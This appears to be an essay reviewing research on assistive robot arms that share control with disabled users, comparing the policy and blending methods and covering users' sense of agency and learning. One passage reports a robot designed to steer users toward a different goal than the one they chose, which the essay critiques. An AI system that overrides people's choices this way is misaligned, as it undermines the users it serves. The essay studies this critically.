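The time saved by assistance has to make up for a weaker sense of agency as well as a loss of authority. Collier and colleagues draw on the comparator model from cognitive science, in which people compare what they expected an action to do with what happened, and a noticeable mismatch weakens their sense of agency. They measured the mismatch as the angle between the user's command and the robot's motion, and found that larger angles went with lower ratings of agency.

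The earlier example with two objects shows how the policy method produces such mismatches. The hand starts half a metre from the objects, and each is equally likely to be the goal. If the user pushes right at full speed, the robot adds a forward motion of almost the same size, so the hand initially moves about 44 degrees away from the direction of the push. A blending robot that hasn't started to help moves the hand exactly as commanded.

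The policy method can also move the arm when the user isn't pushing at all. With no command to compare with the motion, the angle is undefined, so the measure would miss the mismatch. This case may disturb users most, and it couldn't arise in the study by Collier and colleagues, where the arm stopped whenever the user let go. The grasping user who complained that the robot had a mind of its own may have been reacting to this kind of motion.

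However, the policy method also moved the fork without a command in the feeding study, and users still preferred it to blending, possibly because they could see the purpose of the motion. A fork has to point down before it can spear food, so the robot was doing something the user was about to do anyway. A hand that drifts towards the middle of three objects may seem to have no particular target. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers didn't ask users whether they understood the robot's motion.

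But making the robot more predictable might not restore users' feeling of control. In the experiments by Jobert and colleagues, predictability affected their sense of agency only when the system gave the least assistance.

Users may also have less patience with a robot's poor performance than with their own. Kim and colleagues drew this conclusion because needing more clicks was strongly correlated with lower satisfaction in their autonomous group (r = −0.90) but only weakly in their manual group (r = −0.30). However, each group had only about five people, so one unusual person could have produced most of this difference. The manual users' satisfaction also varied very little, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

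Participants in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study were more forgiving. On average, they said they could tolerate the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and failing to bring it to their mouth properly about 25% of the time. Nobody perceived a deliberate five-second delay before the robot's approach as an error. These answers concerned errors from which the robot recovered after one attempt, so people might be less patient with a robot that kept failing.

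### Help with the tedious part

Javdani and colleagues emphasize timing most, concluding that the amount of assistance mattered less than whether it came when people needed it. In the feeding study, the policy method helped turn the fork from the start, while blending usually began helping too late to assist with the turn. The researchers add that helping only with the part users could already do well caused extra frustration.

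Turning the fork with the joystick was especially tedious because the rotations were split between two modes. With the policy method, many users gave little input until the robot had turned the fork and brought it near the food, steps that were the same for every bite. They then used the joystick to indicate which bite they wanted and line up the fork.

In the grasping study, users had no equivalent chore. The joysticks couldn't rotate the hand, so under either method the robot had to do any rotation that a grasp required. Blending provided this help near the object, which was soon enough. The policy method also helped early, by moving the hand across the open table, but users could already do that by pushing a joystick forward, so the early help saved time but removed little work that they disliked.

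This explanation fits the feeding users' low opinion of blending, which left them the worst part of the job and took away some of their control during the rest. It also fits the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in which automating one of three quick decisions didn't reduce the effort that people reported. Choosing how a robot should spear a piece of apple takes one press of a button, so a robot that makes the choice itself saves the user very little effort.

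Users didn't significantly prefer the policy method to direct teleoperation, even though direct teleoperation gave no help with the fork. The policy method saved about as much work compared with direct teleoperation as it did compared with blending, but users gave up more control, because they felt most in control with direct teleoperation. If users value control for its own sake, they should prefer the policy method less strongly over direct teleoperation than over blending. The study may also have been too small to detect a preference.

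This explanation's main weakness is that the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, partly from users' comments. Turning the fork was also what made the feeding task hard, so the two joystick studies can't separate the effect of helping with a difficult task from the effect of helping with its most tedious part. Users ranked blending low, which supports the second explanation, but the difference between blending and direct teleoperation wasn't significant.

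In *Uncovering People's Preferences for Robot Autonomy in Assistive Teleoperation*, Collier and Admoni planned an experiment that would have tested the idea more directly. People would guide a loop along a bent wire with a robot arm, using a dial to adjust the amount of assistance as they went. The researchers predicted that users would ask for more help with rotating the hand than with moving it from place to place, and that in difficult grasps they would turn up the assistance when they changed from large movements to fine ones.

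The dial study that Collier and colleagues later published didn't test the prediction about rotation, because its tasks involved no rotation. Its tasks did include grasping a thin water bottle, which was easy, and a golf ball on a tee, which was harder. Users could turn the dial up for the final approach, but they didn't adjust it at all in two thirds of the trials and made a noticeable change in only 15.6%.

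This could mean that people don't much care when help arrives. But the researchers suspect that using the dial and joystick together was too demanding, and reaching straight for a single object has no step as tedious as turning a fork through several control modes.

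## How users change their behaviour in response to assistance

Users can change how much of the work a robot does by letting go of the joystick and leaving it to do the reaching, or by using the joystick to oppose the robot. Both methods use a predictor that assumes people do neither, but recordings from the grasping study show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

### Two users of the same assistance

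Javdani and colleagues plotted two users' commands alongside the assistance the robot gave and the assistance it would have given if it had known the goal. One user preferred the policy method and the other preferred blending.

The user who preferred the policy method was the one described earlier who never pushed the joystick along one axis. This user gave just enough input to direct the robot to the right object.

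The user who preferred blending sometimes gave commands that opposed the policy method's assistance, including along that axis. These commands would also have opposed a robot that knew the goal, so a better predictor wouldn't have ended the conflict. Javdani and colleagues suspect the cause was the cost function, which didn't make the robot carry out the task the way this user wanted.

It isn't clear whether the dislike or the resistance came first. People may have disliked the policy method because it moved the hand in ways they didn't want, or may have resisted it because they hadn't yet learned to rely on it.

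### How silence and resistance mislead the predictor

A user who lets go of the joystick may be happy with where the hand is going. If it is moving towards the cup, their silence is some evidence that they want the cup. The predictor misses this because it treats silence as the behaviour of someone with no assistance, whose hand would simply stay where it was:

$$P(\text{no command} \mid x, g) \propto e^{-C_g(x)}$$

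Here $C_g(x)$ is the cost of spending one more step at the current pose $x$ when the goal is $g$. When the hand is far from every object, this cost is the same for all goals, so the belief doesn't change even while the robot moves the hand.

When the robot's hand is close to an object, the same rule treats a lack of commands as overly strong evidence that the user wants that object, so Newman and colleagues changed the algorithm for HARMONIC. Suppose each step without a command has a cost of 0.5 if the goal is a distant object and 0.25 if it is a nearby one. Ten such steps raise the belief that the user wants the nearby object from 0.50 to 0.92. That increase would be reasonable if the user had steered the hand there and stopped, but not if the robot had moved it there by itself.

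Resistance misleads the predictor in a different way. In the earlier example with a cup on the left and a block on the right, three pushes to the left raised the belief in the cup to 0.95. Suppose the robot then moves left faster than the user likes, and the user, who still wants the cup, pushes right to slow it down. The predictor counts this as evidence for the block. One push lowers the belief in the cup to 0.88, a second to 0.73 and a third to 0.50, at which point the robot helps towards the block as much as towards the cup.

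Until the hand came near an object, blending left users in the grasping study to steer without assistance, as the predictor assumed. They therefore had less to react to than under the policy method, which gave them a reason to change their behaviour from the start.

### Learning how each user reacts

In his thesis, Javdani tried to solve this problem by having the robot learn how each person responds to its help. He tested the idea in a computer game with 55 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, after excluding people who didn't finish the long task or failed an attention-check question.

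Players moved a simulated robot across a grid to a goal that the program didn't know. One control mode moved the robot left and right, and the other moved it up and down. Each mode switch took 800 milliseconds, to imitate the burden of switching modes on a real arm, while a move took 80 milliseconds onto an ordinary square and 240 onto a slow one. The only help the assistance could give was to switch modes for the player. On some maps, a shorter route was worth taking only if the player trusted the robot to switch at the right moment.

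Each person first played 26 trials without assistance, from which the program learned how they steered alone. They then played the same 27 test trials under three conditions, in varying order: no assistance, assistance with the standard predictor, and assistance with a predictor that learned from their reactions.

The learned predictor began as the model of how the person steered alone. It then changed as little as possible while matching how they behaved with assistance. Javdani measured the change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Minimising it gives a model of the form

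$$P_{\text{new}}(u \mid h) \propto P_{\text{alone}}(u \mid h)\, e^{\theta \cdot f(u,h)}$$

where $u$ is the player's next command and $h$ is the recent history of the trial. The features $f$ describe the command, and the program chooses the weights $\theta$ so that the model predicts the average features it has observed. Some features recorded whether the player had opposed the assistance in the last few steps. Another compared the cost of finishing alone with the cost of finishing with ideal help, which shows whether the player tends to rely on the robot.

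Suppose the original model gives a 30% chance that a player will switch modes next, but this player usually waits for the robot to do it. If the learned factor for switching is 0.2, the chance falls to about 8%, so the robot can switch modes with little risk that the player will switch at the same moment and undo the change.

The robot used the new model both to infer the goal and to plan. For each possible action, it simulated the next few steps, counting a penalty if it predicted that the player would oppose the action and a benefit if it predicted that the player would rely on it. After every trial, it retrained the model on the old and new data, because each change in the assistance could also change how the player reacted.

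| Measure | No assistance | Standard predictor | Learned predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a trial | 35.7 | 18.8 | 18.1 |
| Share of steps on which player and robot both switched modes, undoing each other | – | 0.057 | 0.033 |

The cost, which is proportional to the delays players experienced, differed significantly between all three conditions, though the difference between the two predictors was only narrowly significant (p = 0.039). The learned predictor reduced clashes by about 42% (p = 0.015) but the cost by only 4%. Assistance with the standard predictor had already produced 96% of the total reduction in cost, so its false assumption about users did little harm in this game. It might do more harm on a real robot arm, which moves continuously and gives people more to react to.

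The two assisted conditions also differed in planning, since only the learned predictor was used with a simulation of the next few steps, so the study can't show how much of the small improvement came from better predictions and how much from looking ahead.

Players felt more in control without assistance than with the learned predictor (p = 0.005). No other difference in the feeling of control was significant, so there is no evidence that fewer clashes made people feel more in control.

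Costs and clashes also fell over the trials with the standard predictor, which never changed, so the players must have been learning too. Part of the fall in cost could have come from players getting used to the game, but the fall in clashes suggests that they were learning to predict when the robot would switch modes.

Javdani didn't test blending, because the robot either switches modes or doesn't, which leaves nothing to blend. The study therefore can't show whether learning users' reactions would help one method more than the other. His technique was also limited to small discrete problems or sampling, because simulating future steps takes a lot of computation. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) addresses the same problem, treating the user's behaviour as unknown and possibly changing, and adjusting the assistance to what the robot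 observes.

### People who learn to steer the assistance

Aronson and Short argue that people learn to operate an assisted robot the same way they learn to operate anything else, by watching how it responds. In one of their experiments, 24 people used the arrow keys to steer a spiked ball around a computer screen and pop drifting bubbles. The ball could cross the window in under a second, which made it hard to control.

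Everyone played for one minute without assistance, one minute with an equal blend, and one minute in which the assistance alone moved the ball and the keys served only as evidence of which bubble the player wanted. The order varied between players. They popped more bubbles with each increase in assistance, and their descriptions of how they played also changed:

| Strategy | No assistance | Equal blend | Assistance alone |
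|---|---|---|---|
| Specific tactics, such as moving along diagonals | 16 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Steering in a general direction | 3 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Pressing keys at random | 1 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Giving as little input as possible | 0 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 8 of 24 |

The recorded key presses support these accounts. Players changed direction less as the assistance increased, and all three conditions differed significantly.

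Pressing keys at random did little harm here because every bubble was worth the same, so the program could go after any of them. Someone who wants a particular bite of food couldn't use a robot this way, because the predictor treats every press as deliberate and random presses should ruin its guess about the goal.

The other experiment took place on a public walkway at a university, where people used a Kinova arm to pick up either of two cups of sweets. The "assistance" had no information about the cups and pulled the hand towards three false goals in a triangle around them. The 30 people whose data the researchers analysed made eight attempts each, with no practice beforehand. For the first four attempts, the user and the robot had equal shares of control. The researchers then made the task easier or harder, or left it the same, depending on how well each person had done.

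People succeeded in 42 of the first 120 attempts, and everyone succeeded in at least one of their eight. Some began by moving the arm around to see how it responded. Others looked for a position above a cup where the hand would stay still, then started to lower the hand.

To test whether people improved, Aronson and Short compared the first two attempts in each set of four with the last two. Thirteen people had one more success in the later attempts, four had one fewer and thirteen had the same number (p < 0.03). But from one set to the next, the nine people who stayed at the original difficulty went from 18 successes in 36 attempts to 16 in 36. The researchers had moved the false goals between those sets, which may have undone some of what these people had learned. Every attempt also included interference, so part of the improvement could have come from getting used to the arm.

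If people can succeed with assistance that works against them, some of their success with useful assistance may also be their own doing. Aronson and Short therefore argue that researchers shouldn't credit the algorithm alone when performance improves. The grasping user who never pushed along one axis saved effort partly by noticing that the robot would handle it. A user who kept steering as if alone would have pushed along that axis too, and saved less effort. The savings in the joystick studies are real, but they depend on both the method and what users had learned in a few minutes.

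### Confidence that builds up unseen

*Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) treats hindsight optimization as a system that the user controls. It shows that the robot's confidence in a goal can grow without limit, because each command adds to a running total, the log odds. In the cup-and-block example, each push to the left adds 1. After ten pushes, a user who changes their mind has to push right ten times before the robot rates the two goals equally likely again. The robot behaves almost identically at totals of 5 and 10, so the user can't see how much they have to undo.

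Aronson and Short suggest making the robot gradually forget:

$$\ell_t = k\,\ell_{t-1} + v_t$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the running total at step $t$, $v_t$ is the evidence from the latest command, and $k$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.8$, the total in the example cannot exceed 5, which corresponds to a belief of 99.3%. Four pushes to the right are then enough to make the block the more likely goal, however long the user has been pushing left. They didn't test this change with users.

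Aronson and Short also analyse a simple case in which only the assistance moves the robot and there are no obstacles. When the robot is outside the area enclosed by the goals, it heads into that area whatever the user does. Inside the area, it moves towards the average position of the goals, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. The user's commands shift this average, so the user is steering an invisible point that the robot follows. They compare this to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control, and suggest that this indirect control may be why people remain dissatisfied with assistance that makes them faster.

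The explanation fits the complaints about unexpected motion, but it probably overstates the problem in the joystick studies, where the user's command also moved the arm directly. It applies more closely to the cup experiment, where the cups stood inside the triangle of false goals, so a user could shift the robot's belief until the assistance held the hand still above a cup.

### When the robot changes the user's goal

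People may also change what they are trying to reach. The policy method assumes that they don't, but Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, designed a robot that sometimes encourages them to. Their POMDP treats the user's goal and adaptability as hidden. Adaptability is the probability that the user will switch to the goal the robot seems to be heading for. The robot estimates both from the user's joystick input, which doesn't move the arm directly.

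The robot's reward function gives 11 points for reaching the better goal and 10 for reaching the other, and subtracts 0.32 points for each step on which the robot clearly disagrees with the user. Because the better goal earns only one extra point, insisting on it raises the robot's total reward if the user gives in within about three steps, but not if they take four. Without the penalty, the robot would always go to the better goal, whatever the user did.

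In the experiment, 51 people used an assistive arm to clear two bottles from a table. Each person chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then defined the other one as the better goal. One group's robot always went to the better bottle. Another group's robot followed the user's preference, using its whole belief about the user's goal to choose how to assist, as in the policy method. The third group used the robot that estimated their adaptability. Everyone did the task three times.

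With the robot that estimated adaptability, 12 of 16 people switched to the other bottle at least once, and nine did so in the final trial. Only two of 17 people switched with the robot that followed their preference. The robot's motion therefore seems to have caused most of the switching.

People rated their trust in the robot that estimated adaptability at 3.94 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. They trusted it more than the robot that always went to the better bottle (p = 0.010) and rated working with it more highly (p = 0.017). Neither rating differed significantly from that of the robot that followed the user's preference, which had the highest average trust.

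Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that their robot improved performance while retaining trust. But the better bottle was simply the one the person hadn't chosen, so the performance score measured how often people went along with the robot. The results show that a robot can change people's choices without a clear loss of trust, but not that people benefit from the change. The researchers told the two groups with adaptive robots that the robot might not follow their inputs. They don't report warning the remaining group, so surprise may partly explain that group's lower trust.

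Users couldn't have improved the results of either joystick study by changing their goal. In the grasping study they had to pick up each object in turn, and in the feeding study they named their bite in advance, so taking a different one counted as a failure. At home, nobody would record the user's first choice, so if the robot moved towards a different piece of food and the user accepted it, the meal would look like a success.

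### Would practice change what people prefer?

Some users in the grasping study thought that the policy method took practice and that they might come to like it more. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), a study of people with limited arm mobility, participants had to learn to use a pair of glasses and a new control method at the same time. This was mentally tiring and probably affected their opinion of the method, so ratings from a first session may partly measure how hard a system is to learn.

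Practice makes people better at steering with less help. In a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, Kim and colleagues found that the manual group became much faster and needed fewer commands, while the autonomous group mainly became more consistent. Blending leaves more of the steering to the user than POMDP-based assistance does, so its users may have more to gain from practice. POMDP-based assistance could therefore lose some of its speed advantage.

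The closest recent evidence is a 12-day study of a single user, *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026). The user, a 39-year-old man with quadriplegia, controlled a mobile robot in his home through fabric sleeves that detected muscle signals in his forearms. During the last seven days, he used the robot daily to fetch a cup and drink from it.

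Without assistance, his time for this task fell by about 33 seconds a day. From the fourth of those days, he could also name an object and have the robot help line up its arm with it. His time with this help fell by about 55 seconds a day and varied less than his unassisted time. He also learned to get better results from the robot by placing objects where its camera could see them and asking for a "cup with lid" instead of a "cup". By the last day, he was faster with assistance than when steering alone, and he rated it more usable, with about the same workload.

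This shows that someone can keep learning to use assistance for days, whereas people in the joystick studies had only minutes. But he got help with alignment after he had practised the task, and the trend with that help covers at most four days. The robot added its motion to his command, as in the policy method, but it helped with only one object at a time and didn't have to infer which one he wanted. His experience therefore can't show whether people would come to prefer hedging.

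Practising with assistance may also leave people less able to manage without it. In *Proximal State Nudging* (2026), 60 people practised simulated driving, and assistance designed to teach them improved their unassisted driving by up to seven times as much as ordinary blending did. If strong assistance on a robot arm also limits learning, long-term users might come to prefer it partly because they never became good at steering alone.

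No repeated-use study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the policy and blend methods. *One Body, Two Minds* (2026) followed four people through extended practice with a wearable robotic hand, but all four used the same control model.

Practice may matter more for grasping than for feeding. With more practice, some grasping users might have learned to let the robot do the reaching, although this wouldn't have helped the user who disagreed with the robot's motion even when it was moving toward the right goal. The feeding users liked the policy method largely because it spared them from switching modes and turning the fork. In the study by Herlant and colleagues, people didn't get significantly faster at switching modes over half an hour, so users could still prefer the policy method for this reason well beyond a first session.
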